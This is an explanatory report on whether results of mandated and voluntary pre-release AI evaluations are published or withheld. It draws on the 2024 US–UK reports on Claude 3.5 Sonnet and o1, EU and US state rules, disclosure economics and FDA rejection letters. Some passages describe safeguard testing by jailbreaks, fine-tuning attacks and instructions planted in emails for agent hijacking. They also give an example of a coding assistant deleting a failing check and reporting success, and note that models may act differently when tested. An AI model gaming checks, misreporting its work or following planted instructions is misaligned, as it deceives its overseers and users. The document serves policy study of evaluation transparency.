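# Publishing or withholding the results of mandated pre-release AI evaluations

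## What a pre-release evaluation produces and who might see it

A pre-release evaluation tests an AI model's capabilities or safeguards before the public can use the model. Developers run many of these tests themselves. Outsiders run others, including government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which replaced the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) at the standards agency NIST in 2025. CAISI has completed more than 40 assessments, some of them of unreleased models, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. Developers agreed to take part in these assessments. A law or regulator requires a mandated evaluation. Few mandates exist, so most knowledge about handling test results comes from voluntary testing.

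Once a test ends, someone has to decide who learns the result, based on what the test measured, how much of the result would be disclosed and who is asking.

### Three kinds of test

A capability test measures what a model can do when testers try to get the best out of it. A harmless example comes from the voluntary joint US and UK testing of OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. US AISI gave o1 software tools and a public set of challenges to improve the quality or speed of a machine-learning program. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 averaged 48%, against 49% for the best comparison model, on a scale where 0% meant no improvement and 100% meant the most that humans had managed. Testers use much the same set-up to test hacking ability. A model that refuses a task will look less capable than it is, so developers sometimes give CAISI a version with weaker guardrails.

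A safeguard test measures how well the protections around a model hold. For example, an online shop might give its chatbot a discount code with instructions never to reveal it. Testers hold 100 conversations in which they try to get the code by claiming to be staff, asking for it backwards, or wrapping the request in a story, and they count how often it leaks. With the most capable models, the safeguard is often a refusal to help with something like a weapon, and attackers have stronger methods. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that the model does not refuse it. A fine-tuning attack means training the model a little further until it stops refusing. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, commits signatories to testing their safeguards against attacks like these.

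Testers also examine what the model tends to do when nobody has asked for harm. The European drafters call these tendencies "propensities", and their list includes deception and resistance to changes in the model's goals. For example, testers might give a programming assistant a program that fails an automatic check and ask it to get the check to pass. The assistant can repair the program, or it can delete the check and report success, and testers count how often it deletes the check. These results are probably the hardest to trust, because a model may detect that it is being tested and act differently than it would in ordinary use.

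An adverse finding is a result that shows a dangerous capability, a failing safeguard or harmful behaviour by the model. If the shop's chatbot leaks its code in 30 of the 100 conversations, that is an adverse finding about a safeguard, and the shop can fix the problem by changing the code. A far more serious case came in 2026, when Anthropic held its Mythos model back from general release because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. According to Ball and Frazier's *Kicking the Tires* (2026), UK AISI then found that Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability. The same attack would take people 20 hours.

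An adverse finding does not by itself block a release. Developers that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) (2025) commit to releasing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. If the risks are too high, they can add safeguards and assess the model again. A finished evaluation may therefore contain an alarming capability score, a reassuring safeguard score and an argument that the safeguards make up for the capability. Someone who sees only one of these will misjudge the model.

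### Five levels of detail

The level of detail is how much of a result someone discloses. The shop's chatbot can illustrate all five.

| Level of detail | What a reader learns about the chatbot |
|---|---|
| That a test took place | An outside firm tested the chatbot before launch. |
| Verdict | The safeguard failed. |
| Scores | The chatbot leaked the code in 30 of 100 conversations. |
| Methods | Testers posed as staff, asked for the code backwards or told stories, and a program searched the replies for the code. |
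| Test items and transcripts | The exact messages and replies, including the 30 exchanges that worked. |

A stranger can do little harm with the verdict. Anyone holding the transcripts can copy out a message that worked.

Some developers disclose little beyond the fact that testing took place. In its survey response for the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the developer xAI stated that it had commissioned outside tests but did not name the testers. Signatories of the European code, by contrast, give the regulator at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more on request.

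The levels do not always build on one another. A developer can publish its methods but not its scores, or publish scores that mean little without the methods. For example, readers cannot interpret o1's 48% without knowing that 100% stood for the best human result. NIST also disclosed that the tested version had trouble using tools, that the testers had worked around this, and that a better-tuned version might do better on many of the tests. These details about method also change how readers should interpret the score.

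### Seven audiences

The people who might learn a result fall into seven groups:

- The developer, which needs the result in order to fix anything. US AISI and UK AISI gave OpenAI their findings on o1 before its release.
- The evaluator. An outside tester knows what it found but may have no right to publish it. Limits can also run the other way: signatories of the European code promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluator's test runs without express permission.
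- The regulator, such as the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.
- Security agencies. Specialists from the US National Security Agency helped US AISI with its hacking tests of o1, so an agency may be in the room long before any report exists.
- Allied governments, as in the joint work of the US and UK institutes.
- Companies that host the model or build products on it. They inherit its weaknesses, often without having tested it themselves. The US government's voluntary framework of 2026 provides for an overlapping group, "trusted partners", who get early access to some models, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.
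- The public. This includes customers, journalists and independent researchers, and it also includes rivals and attackers. Nobody can publish to some of them only.

Five levels and seven audiences make 35 pairs, each with its own choice to publish or withhold. For example, the shop might give the transcripts to its engineers and the score to the firms that resell its chatbot, but tell customers nothing until it has changed the code.

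Existing rules differ on how much the regulator and the public may see. Under the European code, the AI Office receives the results, methods, scoring and sample transcripts, normally by the time the model goes on the market, and without redactions unless national security law requires some. The public gets a redacted summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. In Illinois, large developers must hire an outside auditor from 2028. The auditor sees unredacted material, but the state authorities, like the public, receive a redacted copy of the audit report. DLA Piper, in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. These audits check whether a company obeys the law and are not tests of a model, but the same choice about who sees the full version arises with test results.

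The 35 choices are not fully independent, because anything released to the public also reaches everyone else. Confidential material can also spread further than its owner intended. For example, the law firm Ropes & Gray warns companies that vulnerability data they share through a new US government clearinghouse might later be disclosed under a subpoena.

### Where the law requires testing or reporting

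At the end of 2026, the EU and China require testing by law, though in different forms, while the United States requires only reporting, and only in some states. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. US federal testing is voluntary, and the executive order of 2 June 2026 establishing the current framework disclaims any licensing or pre-clearance requirement. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish summaries of their own catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, before they deploy a new model. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). China's 2023 interim measures on generative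 AI require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services offered to the public that could sway opinion.

In the EU, the developer does the testing or arranges for it. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, but as a power to investigate, not as a routine check before release. The European Commission could begin to enforce developers' duties only on 2 August 2026, and its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls talks with companies its "first tool of choice". The code of practice is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it and Meta has not, as Soares reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). A developer that does not sign must still satisfy the Commission by other adequate means, so it still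 has to evaluate its models, but it is not bound by the code's detailed commitments about what the AI Office receives.

American law could change soon. Ball and Frazier doubt that a president can compel testing under existing statutes, which leaves the matter to legislators. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The Massachusetts Senate has voted for a rule under which developers' most capable models would have to undergo outside testing for catastrophic risk. The House version lacks it, and the two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree, according to Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026). In the UK, whose institute did much of the early testing,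 the business secretary rejected mandatory testing in December, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

China's record suggests that a duty to test AI models does not ensure that the results are published. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, describes a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the models, only nine of which had results out by launch. The companies may well have tested more models privately.

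### Open-weight models and the interests at stake

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A company that runs a model on its own servers can respond to an adverse finding by repairing a safeguard or switching the model off. Once an open-weight model is released, nobody can recall the copies other people have downloaded, and those people can train the safeguards away. An adverse finding can therefore keep an open-weight model out of circulation only before its release.

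Three interests affect who should learn a result: public knowledge, security and commercial secrecy. Public knowledge is the main reason to disclose, because customers, researchers and voters cannot check a company's claims about its model against tests they never hear about. Security is a reason both to disclose and to withhold, because a network's defenders need a warning but attackers can use the same details. Commercial secrecy concerns trade secrets, which have commercial value because they are secret and which their owners take reasonable steps to keep secret.

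Security and commercial secrecy are easy to confuse, because a description of how a safeguard works may be useful to both competitors and attackers. Illinois developers may redact their audit reports for either reason, and they initially decide what to redact. The published copy must describe and justify each redaction, but only as far as those concerns allow.

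## What the joint US–UK test reports of 2024 published and left out

In late 2024, US AISI and UK AISI jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, then published the results. Both developers took part voluntarily, and no law required the institutes to publish. Newer models do far better on the same kinds of task, so the reports are now more useful as examples of government publication than as measurements. Each runs to dozens of pages, so readers can see fairly exactly how much the two governments were willing to disclose about a commercial model.

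### Who learned the results, and when

Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their report on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and their report on that model followed on 18 December. Both companies saw the institutes' initial findings before release, but Anthropic's customers could not take the results into account until Sonnet had been on sale for four weeks.

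The institutes published each set of results as a short web page and a technical report. The web page on the first model, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, gives two findings for each subject in plain language. The accompanying technical report covers the tests' set-ups, scores and acknowledged weaknesses in 47 pages, and the technical report on o1 does the same in 34.

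### Scores, test sets and margins of error

The Claude report by US AISI and UK AISI covered four domains: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. In the o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covered only the first three and gave no reason for leaving out safeguards. A safeguard test would have had limited value anyway, because the version of o1 they tested lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public version.

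Each institute ran its own tests, and both compared the new model with models that people could already use, so readers can judge whether a release adds much to the existing risk. Both reports used the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview and GPT-4o for comparison, and the o1 report added the upgraded Sonnet. Most of the main numbers fit into one table.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
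|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking, "technical non-expert" level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: hacking, "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 46% or 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning programs | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The hacking challenges follow a format called "capture the flag", in which testers hide a short string of text in a target computer system and the model has to break in and find it. US AISI used Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from public competitions. It gave each model ten attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. By that measure, o1 solved 18 of the 40 and the best comparison models solved 14. The measure is generous, since o1 got full credit for a cryptography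 challenge it solved in only one of ten attempts. Averaged over all attempts, o1 succeeded 35% of the time and the next best model 30%.

The institutes also published margins of error. For tasks that a model either solves or fails, the standard error in the o1 report works out as √(p(1 − p)/(n − 1)), where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. On Cybench, o1 solved 45% of 40 challenges, which gives a margin of plus or minus 8 points. The best comparison models scored 35%, plus or minus 7.6 points. These ranges overlap, so from these figures alone, o1's lead could be an accident of which 40 challenges were in the set. The results for individual challenges are more informative. o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, and three more that none of them did.

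For biology, US AISI used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, for which human experts' scores were also available. One part, SeqQA, has 600 questions about interpreting and handling DNA and protein sequences. US AISI ran it both with and without a programming environment containing standard biology software, because the human experts had also been able to use tools. With tools, the upgraded Sonnet scored slightly above the experts on SeqQA. o1 also gained a lot from the tools but remained slightly below the experts. On the four other parts that US AISI tested, Sonnet did much worse than the experts on three and about as well on the fourth.

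The o1 report shows why such a comparison needs details of the method, which the phrase "near expert level" alone would not give. US AISI rewrote 200 of the SeqQA questions so that the model had to produce an answer instead of picking one. o1 generally scored lower on these, which suggests that the multiple-choice format had raised its scores. But many of its wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 where the answer key had 379.

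The worst results in either report were for Sonnet's safeguards. When US AISI made harmful requests directly, 98% of the model's answers got the lowest of five grades for helpfulness. Under each of the four attacks it tried, at least half got one of the top two grades. UK AISI reused an attack it had developed against the previous Sonnet, without adapting it to the new one. The new model complied with 78% of one set of harmful requests on the first attempt and 98% within five. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting such answers. Both institutes added that other public models had the same weakness.

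That conclusion is the closest either report comes to a verdict. The institutes disclosed the existence of the tests, the scores and much of the method, but they declined to give an overall judgement. Both reports open with a disclaimer that the results do not indicate whether a model "is safe or appropriate for release". The institutes had good reasons for this caution, since they had the models for a limited time and tested a few domains. They also spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so a user with a bigger budget might get more out of the model. The disclaimer was also consistent with existing British policy. In February 2024, techUK (2024), a trade association for the technology industry, had told its members that UK AISI did not intend its evaluations to certify systems as "safe" or "unsafe". Still, the disclaimer left ordinary readers with many numbers and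 little help in deciding how worried to be.

### What the reports left out

The largest gap is in biology, where UK AISI tested both models but published none of the results. Both reports state this in the same sentence, without giving a reason: "UK AISI is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time."

In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, from February 2024, UK AISI said it aimed to publish a selection of results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national-security information. This policy could cover the biology findings, but a reader cannot tell which restrictions applied or whether the findings were alarming. UK AISI had announced headline results on chemistry and biology in its *Fourth progress report* in May 2024, but those results came from models that were already public.

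Using the same sentence in both reports did have the advantage of revealing less than withholding the biology results for only one model would have. If UK AISI published those results only when they were reassuring, withholding them would tell readers that they were not.

The omission matters because the American results cannot substitute for what was left out. LAB-Bench covers ordinary research skills, and US AISI said it had not tested whether the model would help with plainly dangerous activities such as work on biological weapons. The relationship between o1's scores and real-world risk remained uncertain. The two governments therefore published the less sensitive part of their biology evidence, which was probably also the less informative part.

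UK AISI also kept many of its test items private, including 32 of its 47 hacking challenges. The reports describe only eight of the 47, and those briefly. UK AISI did give its reasons for using private challenges. They can resemble a plausible misuse of the model more closely than a public competition does, and a developer cannot have trained its model on the answers. In the Claude report, UK AISI compared scores on public and private challenges to look for signs that the model had been trained on the answers. Scores on the private ones were slightly lower, which is consistent with such training, but there were too few challenges to tell. For the safeguard tests, UK AISI used 46 requests for help with crime from a private set of 115 that it had written in consultation with the Home Office, the British interior ministry.

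Keeping challenges private protects the test but makes its results harder for outsiders to check. Another laboratory could run Cybench on o1 and see whether the score was close to 45%, allowing for US AISI's changes to the benchmark's code, but no outsider could rerun UK AISI's 32 private challenges.

The reports also leave out the details of the attacks on Sonnet's safeguards. The institutes gave only a label for each attack and whether it was public, private or an adaptation of a public one. But US AISI printed in full the instructions it gave to the language model that graded the answers, and it compared that model's grades with those of its own staff on 50 examples. Readers can therefore check how US AISI measured a successful attack, but they cannot repeat the attacks. This omission probably did the public little harm, because customers needed to know how often the safeguards failed,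 and the reports include that.

Some omissions are harder to notice because they are unmarked. The National Security Agency specialists who helped with o1's hacking tests, and others from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, read transcripts of the model's attempts and gave their opinions on its strengths and limits. The o1 report describes this review but doesn't include the opinions. Neither report describes what the developers did after seeing the findings, such as whether Anthropic strengthened a safeguard.

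### Mistakes that outsiders could find

The table above gives two figures for o1 on the UK's apprentice-level challenges because the o1 report gives both. The report's summary of hacking results lists o1 as solving 46% of them, the same as the best comparison model. UK AISI's detailed results, a few pages later, list 36% for o1 and 46% for the upgraded Sonnet. Both passages appear to describe the same test.

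The detailed results list 13 apprentice-level challenges. Six out of 13 is 46%, but no whole number out of 13 gives 36%, the figure in NIST's web summary. Five out of 14 is 36%, and the Claude report had 14 challenges at that level, so a change in the list of challenges may have caused the confusion. The difference is about one challenge and would not change anyone's view of how dangerous o1 was, but it determines whether o1 tied with the best existing model or trailed it.

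The reports contain other small errors. The o1 report refers to nine machine-learning tasks, but its results table lists eight, and the published average covers only those eight. In the Claude report, the best comparison model scores 48% on the machine-learning tasks in the summary and 46% in the table. The same report gives two release dates for the upgraded Sonnet, 10 October and 22 October. Any long document written in a hurry might contain such errors, but readers could find these only because the institutes published the full reports. If the reports had been confidential, only the few people allowed to see them could have noticed the errors, and readers given just a verdict could not have found them at all.

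Publishing both reports also let readers compare results for the upgraded Sonnet, which appears in each. It averaged 57% on the machine-learning tasks in November and 49% in December, after US AISI had changed the limits on how long a model could work and doubled the number of attempts from five to ten. The eight-point drop is nearly as large as Sonnet's nine-point lead over the best comparison model in the first report. A gap of that size between two models in a single report is therefore weak evidence that one is better, and the institutes warned against using the comparisons to choose a product.

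### Reactions to the reports

The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, complained that the Claude results had no consequences. It cited the findings that, with tools, the model at times beat human experts on DNA and protein questions, and that public jailbreaks defeated its safeguards in most cases. The group argued that in any other industry, a product that failed key safety tests would face a recall, and its maker would delay later versions and invest more in safety. It wanted Congress to formally authorise US AISI and let the institute continue its work.

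The group was right that the public could see no consequences. The institutes had no power to block a release, and the model had been available for four weeks by the time they published, so a reader alarmed by the results could only complain. Anthropic saw the initial findings before release and may have acted on them, but the reports do not include its response, so outsiders cannot tell whether it fixed a problem or ignored it. A few lines on that response would have partly answered the group's complaint.

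The biology half of the argument is much weaker than the safeguards half. Sonnet beat the experts on one part of a multiple-choice test of ordinary research skills and fell well short of them on three others. Getting from those skills to helping engineer a pathogen takes several more steps, and US AISI had tested none of them. The safeguards half is supported by two institutes that reached the same result with separate tests. Other models had the same weakness, which may explain why nobody singled out Anthropic but also makes the underlying problem bigger.

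Developers have raised a different objection, that the British and American institutes do not use standardised tests. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic repeated this complaint even though they submitted models to UK AISI. In the o1 report, the two institutes' hacking challenges ranked the model differently. o1 came first among the five models on the American challenges, but on the easiest British ones it scored 79%, well behind the upgraded Sonnet's 90%. A developer or a critic could quote whichever result they liked, but publishing both at least lets readers see that the ranking depends on the test.

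### The one joint report that followed

The two institutes published no further joint report on an individual model until July 2026, by which time US AISI had become CAISI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concerned a model from Moonshot AI, a Beijing company. Moonshot had put Kimi K3 into service on 16 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July. The institutes published the report on 23 July, too late for a pre-release evaluation of the service but four days before the deadline for the weights.

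The report on Kimi K3 is narrower than the 2024 reports and covers only hacking. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn known software flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.2, the strongest earlier open-weight model, had scored 24%. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choosing, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so on about 20 tasks. In the simulated attack on a corporate network that UK AISI had also used to test Mythos, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten.

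The institutes also reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting any of this. Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Unlike in 2024, the public had an adverse finding about safeguards before the release, which could not be reversed. There is no sign that the finding affected Moonshot's decision. The institutes did not request a delay in their report, and its main finding, that Kimi K3 was well behind the best models, was fairly reassuring.

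The posts UK AISI had listed by 26 October 2026 include no other joint report on a particular model, so the o1 report seems to be the last that the two governments published together on an American company's model. CAISI has evaluated some Chinese models on its own, including Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking.

### Pooled results and named models in the UK

The 2024 reports were unusually detailed for UK AISI too. By October 2024, the institute had run several pre-release tests and reported results on four models. A little over a year later it had tested more than 30 models, but the titles and descriptions of its posts up to the end of 2025 name only five of them as subjects of an evaluation. In December 2025 the institute acknowledged that it had so far shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. It explained in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*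 that it was changing course because AI was developing so fast that the public needed clear evidence about it.

The change was a move to pooled reporting. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines two years of tests and does not label individual models or companies. Many of its charts track the best score that any tested model had reached by a given date. They show that in late 2023 models succeeded at fewer than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks, and that two years later the best ones averaged 50%. The 2024 reports counted a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, whereas the 50% is an average over all attempts. Progress since o1 is therefore probably greater than comparing the 2024 percentages with the 50% suggests.

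Pooling results also allowed UK AISI to publish on biology. The Trends Report describes a private set of more than 280 open-ended questions on which experts with doctorates or similar experience scored 38%. The best models now beat that score by up to 60%, which puts the top score at about 61%. UK AISI withheld the details of its high-risk tasks and said this was to prevent misuse. It had given no reason in 2024. The public thus learned how capable the leading models had become in the subject, but it still does not know how Sonnet or o1 did, because the institute disclosed nothing about their biology results.

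The results on safeguards show most clearly what is lost by pooling. UK AISI found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request for every system it tested. An expert needed ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. Anyone choosing between the two would want to know which was which, but the report calls the second one only "Model B". This spares the company with the weak safeguards embarrassment and denies the other company credit. UK AISI explained that it wanted to show broad trends and not to compare developers. Companies may also be more willing to volunteer their models if bad results will not be published under their names.

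The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives transparency and public trust as reasons for publishing the pooled results. It says the institute also uses findings from its tests in its everyday work with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts. For most of the models tested by then, those groups could use findings on individual models, while the public saw only the overall trend.

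UK AISI has published results for named models as well as pooled results. In November 2025 it reported on how three Claude models behaved, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. In 2026 it published separate reports on the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and on GPT-6 Astra's tendency to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. It also disclosed an incident in its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. In July 2026 it named the two open-weight models in a study of how far such models trail the leading models at hacking. That study used internal tests from 2025 for comparison, so some results become public only when a later study draws on them.

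Among UK AISI's posts up to late October 2026 that name a general-purpose model in their title or description, all but the two joint reports of 2024 deal with hacking, safeguards or the model's behaviour. The biology results in those two reports are American. UK AISI's own biology findings on such models have reached the public in pooled form or as headlines. The institute said in December 2025 that it aimed to publish regular editions of the Trends Report, but ten months later its list of posts included no second edition.

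## What publication does for incentives, outside checking and public trust

Publishing a test result can do good in three ways. A developer that expects outsiders to see its results has a reason to fix problems first and to describe its model accurately. Outsiders can look for mistakes, both in the test and in what the company says about it. The public can also judge the regulator, which could otherwise ignore a bad result without anyone finding out. Governments have published too few AI test results to measure these effects well. The best evidence comes from medicines and banks, where the law has long required evaluations.

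### When silence gives a developer away

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when companies voluntarily reveal bad news about their products. Suppose a test measures the percentage of attacks that a model's safeguards block. Every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and customers value a model by the score they expect it to have. Suppose also that publishing costs nothing, developers who publish tell the truth, and everyone knows that every model has been tested.

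If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100 and no developer published, customers would expect a score of 50 from each model. Developers with scores above 50 would gain by publishing, so they would publish. Customers would then expect 25 from the models that remained silent, and developers with scores between 25 and 50 would publish too. The expectation would next fall to 12.5, and so on, until only a developer with a score of 0 had nothing to gain. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling. These developers would publish without being ordered to, because customers would treat silence as the worst possible score.

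In practice, companies withhold plenty of bad news. Dye (1985) argues in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* that managers withhold even information that would move the share price without affecting future earnings, such as a forecast, because outsiders may not know whether the manager has any information to disclose.

In the AI example, let q be the probability that a model is untested, and suppose customers cannot tell which models those are. A silent developer may have a bad score or no score at all. Tested developers stay silent if their score is below some threshold t, which must equal the average score that customers expect from a silent model:

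t = [q × 50 + (1 − q) × (t/100) × (t/2)] ÷ [q + (1 − q) × (t/100)]

The numerator adds up the untested models, which would average 50, and the tested models below t, which average t/2. The denominator is the share of all models without published results. Substituting x = t/100 gives (1 − q)x² + 2qx − q = 0, so t = 100·√q/(1 + √q).

If a quarter of models are untested, the threshold for publishing is a score of 33. Out of 100 models, 25 are untested, 25 have scores below 33 that their developers hide, and 50 have published scores. The hidden scores average about 17 and the untested models would average 50, so customers expect about 33 from any model without a published score. A developer therefore gains by hiding a score below that, such as 20, and publishing one above it, such as 40.

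| Untested models per 100 | Threshold for silence | Models with hidden scores | Models with published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 90 |
| 10 | 24 | 22 | 68 |
| 25 | 33 | 25 | 50 |
| 50 | 41 | 21 | 29 |

A little doubt goes a long way. One untested model among 100 gives cover to nine developers with bad scores.

Publishing only the fact that a model was tested, the lowest level of detail, can therefore change behaviour. If a regulator listed the 75 tested models in the example, customers could tell which 25 developers were hiding their scores, and the unravelling would start. The developers of the untested models would gain, because customers would expect those models to score 50 instead of 33.

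If testing is voluntary, a developer that suspects its model is weak can skip the test and appear on such a list as untested, which looks respectable until customers realize why it wasn't tested. Mandating evaluation removes this option, so a list and a mandate probably work better together than either does alone.

### Where AI departs from the model

The model assumes that everyone agrees which scores are good. This is roughly true for safeguards but often not for capabilities. A security firm that wants help finding flaws in its clients' software would welcome a high hacking score, while a regulator would worry about it. If a developer withholds its hacking score, the score could be embarrassingly low or alarmingly high. Developers have a reason to publish high scores if they care most about sales, and low scores if they care most about regulation. A company that says its AI system is too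 dangerous to release may be advertising the system as well as giving a warning.

An AI evaluation also produces many scores. A developer that runs 20 tests can publish the five best, and readers who don't know about the other 15 can't count the missing scores against it. A useful list of tests would therefore name the subject of each one. In 2024, UK AISI said it was withholding its biology findings on Sonnet and o1, so readers at least knew that those findings existed. But the institute, not the developers, had chosen to withhold them, so readers had no reason to infer bad results for either model.

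Publishing can also harm a developer by giving away a trade secret or a hint to attackers. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* presents Dye's explanation alongside an earlier one from Robert Verrecchia (1983), in which companies stay silent because of such harm. Suppose all scores are equally likely and the harm from publishing is equivalent to losing 10 points. Developers with scores below 20 then stay silent, even when everyone knows about the test. The silent developers' models average 10, so a developer with a score of 20 gains nothing by publishing, because the loss would also leave it with 10. A score usually gives away less than a transcript, so more developers might publish if a regulator asked for less detail.

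Finally, customers have to notice when a company doesn't publish safety results, and react to it. SemiAnalysis's count of 857 releases by nine Chinese companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun) suggests that often they don't. China Economic Review reports that SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the releases, some lesser disclosure for a few others, and no safety disclosure of any kind for 813. If customers treated missing results as the worst possible score, companies would be unlikely to have released 95% of their models without any safety disclosure.

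There are several possible explanations. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company tested a particular release, as in Dye's model. Chinese law requires security assessments only for certain public services, so customers cannot use it to work out which of the 857 models were tested for safety. Customers may also care more about price and ability than about safety, or may have only companies that publish no results to choose from. The count cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also goes back to 2021, when few developers anywhere published such results, and it includes no American companies, so it is not evidence that Chinese developers are unusually secretive.

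Anonymous publication puts little pressure on individual developers, because customers cannot avoid a model that failed if they don't know which one it was. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute with government ties, has found serious risks in Chinese models that companies entered for testing. It reported most of the results anonymously, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

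A government can also test a model itself and publish results that the developer has not reported. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, CAISI listed the developer's results alongside its own. It tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. CAISI planted instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, using the best of 31 public attacks for each situation. It gave the success rates and noted that the developer had reported no results on agent hijacking. An evaluator needs no permission to run such tests once a model's weights are public, but usually needs it before release.

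### What drug companies left out

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a medicine before a company can sell it, so its reviews are a form of mandated pre-release evaluation. When the FDA cannot approve an application as it stands, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that lists the deficiencies. Until 2025 the FDA generally kept these letters confidential unless it later approved the drug, and the public had to rely on what the company chose to announce.

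*Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (Lurie, Chahal and colleagues, 2015) covers all 61 applications that received a first such letter from the FDA's drug centre between August 2008 and June 2013. The researchers worked at the FDA and could read the letters. They split each letter into separate statements, at least three for a letter objecting to a drug's safety, effectiveness and manufacture, and looked for each statement in the company's press release.

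The FDA's 61 letters contained 687 statements, and the companies' press releases mentioned 93 of them, or 14%. The releases mentioned a similar share of the statements on the most important subjects, with 30 of 191 about efficacy and 22 of 150 about safety. For 11 letters the company issued no press release, and for another 13 the release mentioned none of the letter's statements, according to The BMJ's *The many problems of the research enterprise* (2015).

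The omissions included facts that matter to patients and investors. In 32 letters the FDA asked for a new clinical trial, and only 59% of the corresponding press releases mentioned the request, according to Fierce Biotech's *Turns out drugmakers don't tell the whole truth about FDA rejections*. In seven letters the FDA noted a higher death rate among patients who took the drug. Only one company's press release mentioned this, according to AJMC's *Should FDA's Complete Response Letter Be Public Knowledge?* (2015).

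Lurie and colleagues found that the companies' press releases included 14% of the FDA's criticisms and left out the rest. That omission is little evidence of whether what the press releases did say was true. RAPS, a professional society for people who work on regulation, mistakenly reported the figure as the share of the companies' statements that matched the FDA's, which would suggest that the companies made up most of what they said.

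The results also fit the theory quite well. Companies usually announce that they have applied for approval, so investors expect an answer eventually, and in 50 of the 61 cases the company made some kind of announcement. News of the rejection got out, but a letter contained 11 criticisms on average, and companies did not disclose most of them. Investors had no way of knowing how many had been left out.

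The FDA also sends "refuse-to-file" letters, which outsiders are less likely to expect. Within 60 days of receiving an application, it checks whether the application is complete enough to review and sends the company one of these letters if it is not. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, examined 103 of these letters from 2008 to 2017 and searched company press releases and filings with the US securities regulator for any mention of them.

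| | Complete response letters | Refuse-to-file letters |
|---|---|---|
| Letters examined | 61 | 103 |
| Company made an announcement | 50 (82%) | 16 (16%) |
| FDA's reasons that companies disclosed | 93 of 687 (14%) | 35 of 644 (5%) |
| Safety and efficacy reasons disclosed | 52 of 341 (15%) | 11 of 196 (6%) |

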